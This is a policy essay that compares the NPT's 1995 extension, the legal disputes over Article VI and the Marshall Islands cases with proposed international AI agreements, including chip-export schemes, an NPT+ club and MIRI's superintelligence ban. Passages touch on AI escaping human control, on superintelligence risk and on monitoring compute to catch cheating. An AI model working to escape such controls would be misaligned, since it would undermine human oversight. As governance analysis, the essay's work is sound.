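| Make systematic cuts in nuclear weapons, with elimination as the ultimate goal | Large cuts, but stockpiles are growing again |
| Consider further security assurances, possibly in a binding treaty | No general treaty |
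| Hold preparatory meetings that discuss substance | Held, often without agreement |
| Work towards a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction | No such zone |

The principles asked the nuclear powers for "utmost restraint" until the test ban was ready, but China and France both tested bombs that year. On 11 May China's delegate told the conference that governments should conclude a ban as soon as possible. China tested a bomb four days later and another in August. France announced in June that it would end its pause in testing, and carried out explosions on 5 September and 1 October. These tests went against a political promise but did not violate the NPT.

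Public protests against the tests helped strengthen the ban. By the autumn the United States, Britain and France had agreed that it should cover explosions of any size, although American officials had earlier wanted to exempt very small ones. Governments finished the treaty in 1996, as promised, but the deadline applied only to the negotiations, so the United States and China could meet it without ever ratifying the treaty. Still, this was probably the most valuable of the promises, because the five nuclear powers' declared tests ended that year.

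The record on arsenals is also mixed. Malaysia's delegate said in 1995 that the five nuclear-weapon states had about 41,000 warheads, slightly more than in 1970. The total has since fallen steeply, but the United States and Russia had started making cuts before the conference, so it is hard to credit the promise with much of the reduction.

The stronger review process gave members more chances to question the nuclear powers. Canada's delegate, Christopher Westdal, compared it to visiting the dentist "four years out of every five". Review conferences would also identify future steps as well as review past progress, according to NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference*. The 2000 and 2010 conferences agreed on new disarmament steps, but the review process gave members no way to make the nuclear powers carry them out. None of the three preparatory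 meetings before the 2026 conference agreed on recommendations, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, by the Indian think tank IDSA.

Arab states agreed not to oppose the permanent extension in return for a resolution on the Middle East. Fourteen of them had submitted a draft criticising Israel for staying outside the treaty and operating nuclear plants without inspections. The United States refused to single out Israel, and the dispute threatened the whole package until the two sides agreed on a weaker text. This text called on all states in the region to join the treaty and work towards a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The United States, Russia and Britain sponsored it to give it more authority.

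Arab states had accepted permanent restrictions in return for the sponsors' promise to work toward such a zone. The sponsors could not deliver it without Israel, which was outside the NPT and had promised nothing. The 2015 review conference failed because of a dispute over the sponsors' unfulfilled promise.

### Did permanence give away their leverage?

Malaysia's delegate said permanence gave the nuclear powers "carte blanche". He argued that Indonesia's plan would have kept the treaty going almost as reliably, while giving members a legal occasion to judge whether the nuclear powers were disarming. Nigeria's delegate said permanence removed the urgency from disarmament negotiations. The events of 1995 partly support both delegates, because the nuclear powers made several concessions as the decision approached. Under Indonesia's plan, the nuclear powers would have faced a similar deadline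 in 2020.

Supporters of permanence answered that non-nuclear states needed the treaty for their own security. Belarus asked the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference to imagine if there had been no non-proliferation treaty when the Soviet Union broke up and left nuclear weapons in several new countries. If the treaty had ended, each member's neighbours would have been as free to build a bomb as the member itself. According to the Acronym Institute, non-nuclear states "simultaneously wanted and feared" the threat to bring down the treaty. The nuclear powers had good reason to doubt that these states would carry it out.

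This answer is a good argument against a single fixed term, since the approach of the final date would have encouraged countries to prepare for it. It is weaker against Indonesia's plan, under which the treaty would have ended only if a majority chose to end it. But requiring a majority would also have weakened the threat of ending the treaty, because most members wanted it to last and the nuclear powers could have expected them to vote to keep it in 2020. By choosing permanence, non-nuclear states probably lost a useful deadline rather than a real power to end the treaty.

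The non-nuclear states might still have got more in return for making the treaty permanent. Malaysia and others asked for dates for banning the production of bomb material and eliminating nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers refused, seemingly because they were confident of winning a vote. They were confident because of the signatures Canada had collected in support of permanence, and many of the signatories wanted permanence whatever they got in return.

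Members kept their individual right to withdraw. Dhanapala warned after the conference that several developing countries might leave in protest if the nuclear powers ignored their promises. None has done so, even though many of them consider the promises broken. When North Korea announced its withdrawal, it blamed American hostility and pressure from the IAEA rather than slow disarmament.

### When should an AI agreement end?

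Governments negotiating limits on AI would also have to decide how long the limits should last, and many proposals treat them as temporary. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between NATO members and China to cap training compute. Finke surveyed nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties and found that none specified what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. Most only explained how a dissatisfied member could leave.

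Finke compares several ways of deciding when to raise the cap. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but the date would arrive whether or not AI had become safer. Developers who expected the cap to lapse could also spend the time before then preparing. American officials had a similar fear in 1967, that countries would stockpile plutonium. A panel of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments might not accept its verdict. A period without accidents would be easier to measure, but it would reveal little about more powerful systems, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an accident.

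Finke therefore recommends an initial term of five years, with the cap in force from the start. During that time, a new international body would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

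The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments mainly to research and left binding restrictions to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke reverses the order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. The restrictions would come first, and the parties would agree later on the conditions for lifting them.

A short term makes sense for an AI agreement when nobody knows how dangerous AI will be in ten years, but the deadline would favor different countries than the NPT's did. The end of the NPT would have freed mainly the non-nuclear states, so they hoped to use that possibility as leverage over the nuclear powers. The end of a compute cap would free mainly the countries closest to the limit, probably the United States and China. They could demand concessions for renewing it, while a country with no frontier AI would have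 little to threaten them with.

Finke also notes that better algorithms and data would keep improving AI under a fixed cap. The same limit would therefore allow more capable systems in the fifth year than in the first. The new body might need to propose lowering the cap as well as raising it, which Finke's plan does not provide for.

Members could withdraw at four months' notice if extraordinary events made it necessary. Finke bases this period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If an outside country obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and started building a data centre, a member that gave notice that day would be free of the cap by the time the data centre was ready. With a longer notice period, the outside country could overtake the member while it was still bound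 by the cap.

Four months is one month longer than the NPT requires, but shorter than the notice period in most of the 86 international agreements that Finke uses for comparison. The calculation depends on members spotting the construction immediately. A member that noticed it two months late would remain bound for two months after the rival was ready to train. Finke accepts that the notice period would have to change if construction became faster, and that reliable monitoring of computing capacity would give members earlier warning.

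Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. That treaty is a poor precedent, because any party could end it with two years' notice after an initial term, and Japan did. Finke also expects states to be more likely to break an agreement that restricts their decisions too much, which is a good reason to keep a lawful way out.

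## Can the promises be enforced in law?

The Security Council can enforce the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, as long as none of the five nuclear-weapon states uses its veto. The disarmament promise in Article VI has no comparable enforcement. Lawyers disagree about what it requires, and no international court can currently hear a claim against any of the five unless more of them agree to take part.

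### A duty to negotiate or a duty to reach agreement?

A duty to negotiate requires a government to make a serious effort, but the government has complied even if the talks fail. A duty to reach agreement also requires the talks to succeed. Article III of the treaty imposes this stricter duty by requiring non-nuclear states to conclude safeguards agreements by a set deadline. Article VI only commits parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith".

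A duty to negotiate still has legal content. *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI* (Roscini, 2015) collects rulings on what breaches it. In 1957, arbitrators in a dispute between France and Spain listed unjustified walkouts, abnormal delays and systematic refusals to consider the other side's proposals as breaches. In 1969, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, held that talks are not meaningful if either side insists on its own position without considering any change. But courts presume good faith, so the accuser has to prove its absence.

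In an advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice (1996) read Article VI as imposing both duties. The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on the central part of the answer. With the president's casting vote, the court held that such acts would generally be unlawful, but it could not say whether this applied when a state's survival was at stake. The court considered disarmament the best way to end the disagreement over the weapons' legal status. It wrote that Article VI went beyond "a mere obligation of conduct" and required "a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. All fourteen judges agreed that states must pursue negotiations on disarmament and bring them to a conclusion.

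Ford (2007), in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, rejects this reading because advisory opinions do not bind states and nobody had asked the Court what Article VI meant. He adds that the drafters wrote clear commands elsewhere in the treaty, so they could have written "conclude" here if they had meant it. His best argument is that an agreement needs at least two willing governments, so a duty to conclude one would put both in breach if one made an honest offer and the other refused to talk.

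Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, also considers the Court's reading flawed, according to Ford's remarks on Joyner's 2011 book about the treaty. But Joyner argues for a stricter duty than Ford does. He thinks states must pursue negotiations "proactively, diligently, sincerely, and consistently", and he would judge them partly by the 13 steps agreed in 2000. Ford answers that the governments that adopted those steps never indicated they were making law, and that several of the steps are too vague to test.

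Joyner has also argued that measures which only limit or reduce arsenals do not count towards Article VI, because the article refers to disarmament. Under Roscini's middle position, reductions count if they are the first stage of an honest effort to eliminate the weapons, but not if they are a way to delay elimination. This reading is the most convincing because it follows the wording without making it meaningless. However, it is hard to apply, because the same cut in warheads could serve either purpose.

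Ford's own test is similarly hard to apply. Under it, a state complies if it makes a good-faith effort to negotiate, and he accepts that observers would have to judge how serious the effort was from incomplete evidence. The absence of talks in 2026 would therefore not prove that any one state was in breach. Somebody would have to establish who had offered talks, on what terms, and why the others had refused.

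The five nuclear-weapon states acknowledge their obligations under Article VI. In a joint statement of January 2022, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Part II*, they said they remained committed to them. But *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf 2026) reports that the United States said at the close of the 2026 review conference, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

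### The Marshall Islands cases

The Marshall Islands tried to get a binding ruling on disarmament. The United States had tested nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958, while it administered the islands for the United Nations. On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed countries. It accused Britain of failing to pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations, opposing other countries' efforts to start them, and improving its own weapons. It asked the Court to order Britain to take all the steps needed to comply within a year.

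The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Britain, India and Pakistan had done so through general declarations, so the cases against them went ahead. The Marshall Islands invited the other six states to accept jurisdiction for these cases, but none did, according to the Court's judgment in the British case, *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016).

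Of those three countries, only Britain belongs to the NPT. The Marshall Islands therefore had to argue that customary international law obliged India and Pakistan to hold disarmament talks. Customary law comes from what states consistently do in the belief that they are legally required to do it. Roscini doubts that it imposes such a duty, because the nuclear-armed countries' behaviour does not support one.

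The Marshall Islands also sued the United States in a US federal court. The court dismissed the case in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2017. The appeals court held that American courts could not directly enforce Article VI and that disarmament policy was a matter for the political branches.

In October 2016 the International Court of Justice ended the Marshall Islands' three cases without deciding whether anyone had broken a disarmament obligation, because it ruled that no legal dispute had existed when the claims were filed. In the case against Britain, a dispute existed only if Britain knew, or could not have been unaware, that the Marshall Islands "positively opposed" its views. The Marshall Islands relied mainly on a statement it had made at a conference in Mexico two months before filing, that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to meet their legal obligations.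 The Court found this insufficient because Britain had not attended, the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and the statement did not specify what Britain had done wrong.

The Marshall Islands also pointed to General Assembly votes. In December 2013 it had voted for a resolution calling for urgent negotiations on a convention on nuclear weapons, and Britain had voted against. The Court replied that such resolutions contain many points, so a vote on the whole text does not show a state's position on each. It also said that the lawsuit itself could not create the dispute, because Britain would then have had no chance to respond before being sued.

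The judges divided eight to eight on Britain's objection, and President Ronny Abraham's casting vote decided it. The votes in the Indian and Pakistani cases were nine to seven, according to *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, a summary by the law firm Fietta. The tallies differed because Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf voted differently in the British case. He agreed that there was no dispute with India or Pakistan, but argued in a dissent published by the International Court of Justice that the evidence showed an emerging dispute with Britain before the claim was filed.

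One more vote would have overturned the Court's finding that there was no dispute with Britain, but the case would still have failed. Judge Peter Tomka thought there was a dispute, yet he joined eight colleagues in voting not to proceed. He believed the Court could not meaningfully examine Britain's conduct unless the other nuclear-armed states were also before it, because no country would disarm alone.

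Tomka's reasoning resembles a rule the Court has followed since the *Monetary Gold* case of 1954, that it will not judge the conduct of a state absent from the proceedings. *The Uncertain Adjudicatory Future of Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Gilder, 2021) describes the problem this creates for a claimant. If Article VI requires an agreement, Britain can reply that it cannot conclude one alone and that the Court cannot judge the other states. If Article VI requires only negotiation, the claimant has to prove bad faith.

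The weaker duty may therefore be easier to enforce. A court could decide whether Britain had refused an invitation to talks, or voted against holding them, without deciding who was to blame for the lack of a treaty. Judge James Crawford, who dissented, thought the Court should look more closely at what Article VI requires before deciding whether the absence of other states was an obstacle.

In February 2017 Britain excluded all cases about nuclear weapons or disarmament unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also accept the Court's jurisdiction and take part (United Nations, 2017). Without this change, the Marshall Islands could simply have sent a letter setting out its complaint, waited for a reply, and sued again. The UK Government's *International Court of Justice* (2017) gave the reason that Britain's actions on disarmament could not "meaningfully be judged in isolation".

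The declaration also requires six months' written notice of any claim. The International Court of Justice's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017) records that Britain can amend the declaration with immediate effect, so Britain could use those six months to exclude a claim it did not like. The General Assembly could still request an advisory opinion specifically on Article VI without Britain's consent. That would address Ford's complaint that nobody had asked, but the opinion would not be binding.

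### Unequal remedies

A non-nuclear state that breaks its promises faces a more developed procedure. If inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's director general reports it to the agency's board. The board can vote to find the state in breach and refer it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions that every United Nations member must apply. The accused state has no veto in either body.

This procedure is also unreliable, because the five nuclear-weapon states are the Council's permanent members and any of them can veto action against a friendly state. The IAEA board referred North Korea to the Council in 1993, but the Council did not impose broad sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. In 2011 the board referred Syria for secretly building a reactor. Russia and China had voted against the referral, and the Council took no action.

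No inspector checks whether a nuclear-weapon state is negotiating in good faith. Members can complain at a review conference, but the conference works by consensus, so the accused state can block any finding against it. It can also veto a Security Council resolution. Rauf notes that several delegations raised the end of American and Russian arms control at the 2026 conference, but the conference had no way to make the two countries resume talks.

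Part of this inequality comes from the promises themselves, because inspectors cannot check whether a state is negotiating sincerely. The treaty could have given the nuclear-weapon states duties that inspectors could check, such as a halt to making nuclear weapons. In 1967, Mexico proposed asking them only to negotiate such a halt.

### Suspending the treaty for a breach

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows states to respond to a material breach of a treaty by suspending their own obligations. A material breach is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If one member of a multilateral treaty commits such a breach, the others can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty. A specially affected state can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any member except the offender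 can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every member's position, as a secret bomb programme might.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not formally cover the NPT, which is older, and neither France nor the United States is a party to the convention. But lawyers widely treat its main rules on breach as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

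According to Ford, Joyner suggests that the nuclear powers' policies are a material breach, which would let non-nuclear states suspend the treaty in their relations with those powers. Ford objects that this would give everyone permission to acquire nuclear weapons. An Arms Control Association review of Joyner's book traces the argument to his view of the NPT as a contract with three equal purposes, under which a failure on disarmament is as serious as a failure on non-proliferation. The review criticises his selective use of facts.

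Non-nuclear states have not tried this remedy. They would first have to show that Article VI is essential to the treaty and that a particular state has violated it, and no court is available to confirm either point. The convention also requires them to give written notice and normally to wait three months. If another party objects, the states involved must look for a peaceful settlement.

Even a successful legal argument would be of little use. Suspension works best between two countries, because each can withdraw the restraint that the other values. In 2019 the United States suspended the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of a material breach, and Russia suspended it in return. But Brazil, for example, cannot keep its promise to Argentina not to build a bomb while suspending the same promise to the United States. Suspending the promise would have much the same consequences as leaving the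 treaty, and the American arsenal would stay the same. A country willing to accept those consequences could withdraw instead, which does not require it to prove a breach. Brazil refuses new obligations, which is much safer than either.

### How to write a promise that others can test

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, links what poorer countries must do to the help they get from richer ones. The original text gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. China and India wanted financial help as well, and joined only after governments agreed in 1990 to create a fund.

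The 1990 amendment also rewrote Article 5. Under its fifth paragraph, developing countries' capacity to meet the controls, and their implementation of them, "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promised finance and technology transfer. If the help is inadequate, a country that has taken all practicable steps can notify the protocol's secretariat that it cannot comply. The parties must consider the case at their next meeting and decide what to do. Until that meeting, nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against the country.

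The NPT has no equivalent. A non-nuclear state's duties stay the same however little the nuclear-weapon states do. A testable pledge needs a date, a measure, a judge and a consequence, and Article VI lacks nearly all of them:

| Promise | Date | Measure | Judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept safeguards (NPT, Article III) | Continuous once in force | Nuclear material accounted for | IAEA board | Referral to the Security Council |
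| Negotiate disarmament (NPT, Article VI) | "Early", for ending the arms race | Good faith | None | None |
| Finish negotiating a test ban (1995 decision) | 1996 | An agreed text | None | None |
| Help developing countries (Montreal Protocol) | Three-year funding periods | Money and technology delivered | Meeting of the parties | Proceedings paused |

The test ban deadline shows that a date and a clear way to tell whether a promise has been kept can be enough when governments want to keep it. A judge and a consequence for breaking the promise matter more when governments are unwilling to keep it.

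The disappointed side must also be willing to impose the consequence. Rich countries had reason to fear that China and India would go on making ozone-destroying chemicals, because the damage would reach everyone. A non-nuclear state that built a bomb would put itself and its neighbours at risk, so few would believe a threat to build one. A right to suspend payments or optional inspections would be a more believable threat, but probably too weak to change a nuclear power's policy.

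Choosing a judge is difficult when the strongest states have vetoes. The 2015 agreement with Iran got around this by changing what the Security Council would vote on. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, so a veto would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the United Nations restored the sanctions that September, although Russia and China disputed that the move was valid.

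Precise drafting can also discourage states from signing. In 1967 the superpowers refused Mexico's list of disarmament measures, and an article with dates and penalties would probably have prevented a treaty. Finke expects a similar tension in an AI agreement, where states may stay out if the terms leave them too little control. He mentions proposals in which the parties would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any of them could stop another's AI development by withholding its key. This would be faster than any court, but the countries with the most computing power would have to agree to it first. Finke assumes in his own plan that they have not, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement would be damage to a country's reputation.

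## Who has proposed an NPT for AI, and what do critics say?

Researchers have published several plans for an AI agreement that draw on the NPT. Most would let a few leading countries keep building frontier AI while controlling what everyone else can obtain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted an agreement that would stop the leading countries from building it too. Critics doubt that the nuclear model suits a technology with so many civilian uses, especially one that people can copy.

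### Plans built on access to chips

Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The countries that produce the most advanced AI chips would sell them in large quantities only to states whose compliance with safety rules is verified by inspection. Belfield takes the idea from Article III of the NPT, which makes nuclear exports conditional on safeguards.

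To qualify, a country would have to regulate its own AI developers. A company planning a very large training run might have to notify its government and show how it would protect the finished system from theft. A new International AI Agency would set common standards and check that countries applied them, at first by comparing published documents and later by auditing data centres. Participating countries would give up only unregulated frontier AI. A country that failed the checks could not import leading chips until it complied.

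Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of governments could start the scheme. Buyers also can't stockpile chips for long, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive.

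The sellers could impose these conditions on their own, so the buyers' consent would matter less than it did for the NPT. In that respect, the plan is more like the Nuclear Suppliers Group than the treaty.

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) relies on the same control over chips but offers other countries more. The name refers to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech proposing international cooperation on nuclear energy. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep non-members from obtaining dangerous systems. The countries that gain most from AI would have to help the others, particularly poorer ones. They might subsidise the use of their AI models, adapt the models to local needs, reserve computing capacity or pay cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to help write these promises from the start, because many developing countries feel that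 the IAEA's programmes have fallen short.

An international organisation would set the safety standards, and each government would enforce them at home. The organisation's experts would carry out inspections, and members would also assess one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, do. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

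A country could accept shared chips or a copy of an AI model, then leave the agreement and keep them. The countries that lead in AI could avoid this by keeping the models in their own data centres and letting other countries use them remotely, but the leading countries could then cut off access. Iran cites similar experiences with foreign suppliers as a reason to enrich its own uranium.

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes transferring more of the technology itself, through controlled flows of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries. It also proposes development funds set up through the United Nations and the World Bank, and a monitoring and reporting system partly modelled on the IAEA's. The transfers would make recipients less dependent, but a country that left the agreement would also have more technology to take with it.

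The United States has already come close to a tiered system. In its final days, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups for chip exports, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. A week before the rule was due to take effect in May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to replace it with a simpler one. Belfield had expected export controls to last because both American parties support them. The episode suggests that even if some controls remain, their terms can change with the president. This gives buyers a reason to want their access written into a treaty.

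### A club of leading countries

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe a broader model they call NPT+. A few major powers would keep the most advanced AI and could continue developing it. They would agree on norms for its use and prevent it from spreading to other countries. Those countries would receive economic compensation and could use the major powers' AI online without getting a copy.

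The major powers would face few intrusive checks. Governments would mainly track goods that cross borders, such as chips, rather than inspect what the major powers do with them at home. The major powers might disclose their military doctrines to one another while keeping their AI systems secret. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think these states would accept this arrangement more readily than limits on themselves, because it protects their advantage. Cheating would also matter less, since the tenth country to acquire a powerful weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first.

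The same arrangement leaves the leaders free to build something dangerous. The arrangement would work best if the risks levelled off as the technology matured. Nuclear weapons followed that pattern to some extent. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive an attack and strike back, more warheads gained them little, and they could agree on limits. If each more powerful AI system brought a further advantage, the leaders would have a reason to keep taking risks, and having fewer competitors would only delay an accident.

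The three authors conclude that it is too early to choose between NPT+, verified limits on everyone, and a single international organisation with a monopoly on the most advanced AI. But they note that only NPT+ has a strong precedent. They found no clear case of major powers giving up development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

NPT+ would also need constant upkeep. Companies in the leading countries would want to sell to the excluded ones, and governments would be tempted to overlook violations by their friends. During the Cold War, Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a strict system called CoCom. Once the Soviet threat had gone, they replaced it with a weaker arrangement.

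### A ban that includes the leaders

MIRI sees the danger differently. Its plan aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that it could kill everyone whichever country built it. If they are right, allowing only a club of responsible leaders to build superintelligence would not protect anyone.

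Their draft, published in November 2025, would therefore bind the United States and China as well as everyone else. Members would stop training AI above a compute threshold and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. They could keep using existing AI and develop specialised systems, for example for self-driving cars or medical diagnosis. The restrictions could last for decades. The draft suggests lifting them only after researchers have built a long record of solving the problem of control, among other conditions.

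Members would have to move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored buildings. The largest exempt group would be one that cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. A new Coalition Technical Body would check how members used the chips and track new ones from the factory. To enforce the research rules, governments would interview scientists and protect whistleblowers. The draft describes this as feasible because probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

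Countries outside the agreement could not obtain AI chips, and members could impose sanctions on those that tried to build superintelligence. As a last resort, members could attack the facilities involved, which the NPT does not authorize. According to MIRI's *Summary*, they would have to limit the damage, explain their reasons publicly and, except in an emergency, exhaust other means first. The dispute over the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites suggests that governments would argue fiercely over whether a particular attack met these conditions.

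The draft borrows much of its form from the NPT, including the style of its preamble and regular review conferences, which would take place every three years. Its first article is also modeled on the NPT's, but the NPT's bars countries that have nuclear weapons from passing them on, whereas MIRI's bars every member from building superintelligence. The same article appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to a note there, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT. The world has lived with those failures, but the drafters consider one superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

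MIRI's draft would apply the same ban to every country, unlike the NPT, which sets different rules for two classes of states. But it would still give the United States and China more control over the agreement. They would at first be the only members of an Executive Council that decides by unanimous vote, and either could block an amendment. Both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any training run large enough to need monitoring. An Indian company could therefore need permission from two foreign governments, while an American or Chinese company would need permission from its own government and one foreign government.

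### How the plans compare with the NPT

| NPT article | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | NPT+ | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: Do not pass on weapons | Sell leading chips only to compliant states | Keep dangerous models and chips from non-members | Keep advanced AI within the club | Do not build superintelligence or permit it at home |
| II: Do not acquire weapons | No unregulated frontier AI | No frontier AI that fails safety standards | Countries outside the club hold back | Same ban for every member |
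| III: Accept inspections | Checks by a new AI agency | Expert inspections and peer review | Tracking of trade, with few checks on leaders | Monitored chips and on-site inspectors |
| IV: Share peaceful technology | Access to chips | Computing capacity, training or cash | Economic compensation | Continued use of existing and specialised AI |
| V: Provide a service using the leaders' devices | None | Subsidised use of models | Use of models online | None |
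| VI: Negotiate disarmament | None | None | Norms of use only | Leaders stop from the start |
| X: Duration and withdrawal | Not specified | Not specified, but violators face expulsion | Not specified | Lasts until AI is safe, with 12 months' notice to leave |

Online access to the leaders' AI is closer to Article V of the NPT than to Article IV. Article V was meant to give non-nuclear members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without the devices themselves, and online access similarly lets customers use a model without holding a copy. But people want to use AI, whereas hardly anyone ended up wanting the explosions.

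Neither of the chip plans has a counterpart to Article VI. Both would make the leaders follow safety rules, which is more than the NPT requires of the nuclear-weapon states, whose safeguards are voluntary. An inspector could check compliance with some of those rules, such as a requirement that companies report training runs. But the leaders could obey every rule and still increase their lead. The norms in NPT+ might limit how the leaders used AI but would not commit them to having less of it.

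MIRI's draft doesn't need an Article VI, because the leaders would stop when everyone else did. That avoids the NPT's sequence, in which non-nuclear states gave up the bomb first and then waited for the others to disarm. The leaders would also have to give up much more at the start than the nuclear states did. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that the United States would be sacrificing its technological lead.

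Leaving MIRI's agreement would be harder than leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice and has no rule on what the departing state may take with it. During the 12-month notice period, the agreement's council and technical body could take steps to remove the country's ability to pursue superintelligence, and the country would have to cooperate. Finke recommends only four months' notice. A long notice period protects the remaining members, but it may discourage cautious governments from joining.

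### Is AI too useful to restrict?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and collects the main objections to doing so. A common objection is that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is general-purpose, with uses throughout the economy. A country could therefore lose far more by restricting AI than by giving up nuclear weapons.

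One reply is that nuclear technology also has civilian uses. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries while signing arms control agreements with each other. The proposers also try to keep the restrictions narrow. Belfield cites an estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are the relevant kind, and MIRI's draft would leave existing AI in use.

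These replies answer only part of the objection. Belfield's figure is based on the number of chips, and the few that the plan would control are among the most valuable. The same AI chips can also run an existing medical model or train a new, more dangerous one, so a data centre is more like an enrichment plant than a reactor that runs on imported fuel.

O'Keefe accepts that AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Emery-Xu and colleagues go further and say that if ordinary economies depend on chips good enough for dangerous AI, an NPT+ based on withholding those chips could be impossible. Some agreements would still be possible despite this objection, but the leaders would have to offer a great deal of access in return.

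### Can chips stand in for uranium?

Another objection is that AI is software. Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can copy them at almost no cost, which isn't possible with uranium. The proposers therefore concentrate on chips, which have to be manufactured and shipped. In a work that Hatz reviews, Sastry and colleagues support this approach but say that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. They add that controlling chips may achieve little once somebody has released a dangerous model.

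The proposers differ on how to keep advanced models from spreading. O'Keefe would require developers to protect their models from theft and would extend export controls to the weights of dangerous ones. Emery-Xu and his co-authors would let customers use models without downloading them, though they recognise that running AI takes far less equipment than creating it. They say an NPT-style club would need extensive monitoring or very tight control of the hardware if advanced models cannot be contained. MIRI would stop development before anyone trains such a model, which is the most direct solution but works only if governments act in time.

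Better algorithms cause a slower version of the same problem. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above a set amount of computing and leave those below a hundredth of that amount unmonitored. At the estimated rate, a little over four years of progress would let an unmonitored run produce a system as capable as one whose training the draft would ban today. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

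This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips, although its drafters call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. Plans that restrict only chips are more vulnerable to better algorithms. Belfield says large gains from these would make his proposals much less compelling.

More computing power has a similar effect. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause frontier AI but could each resume in secret. The pause can hold as long as neither country loses more from the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it gains from cooperating. As computing power grows, a country that cheats reaches the paused frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last for almost 19 months.

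That is much shorter than the decades MIRI has in mind, but the number depends on the example's assumptions. MIRI's draft would also monitor chip factories and restrict research on more efficient chips, which should slow the growth that shortens Gan's pause. But the existing chips would remain, so a country that openly broke the agreement might be able to move quickly. Scher and his co-authors estimate that if members dismantled the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. They chose not to require this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

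### Do governments agree about the danger?

The NPT's negotiators had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Several writers in Hatz's review argue that nothing comparable has produced agreement about the dangers of AI. Scher and his co-authors concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the risk, and argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify an agreement. Until then, they suggest that governments take smaller steps, such as exchanging information and notifying each other of major training runs.

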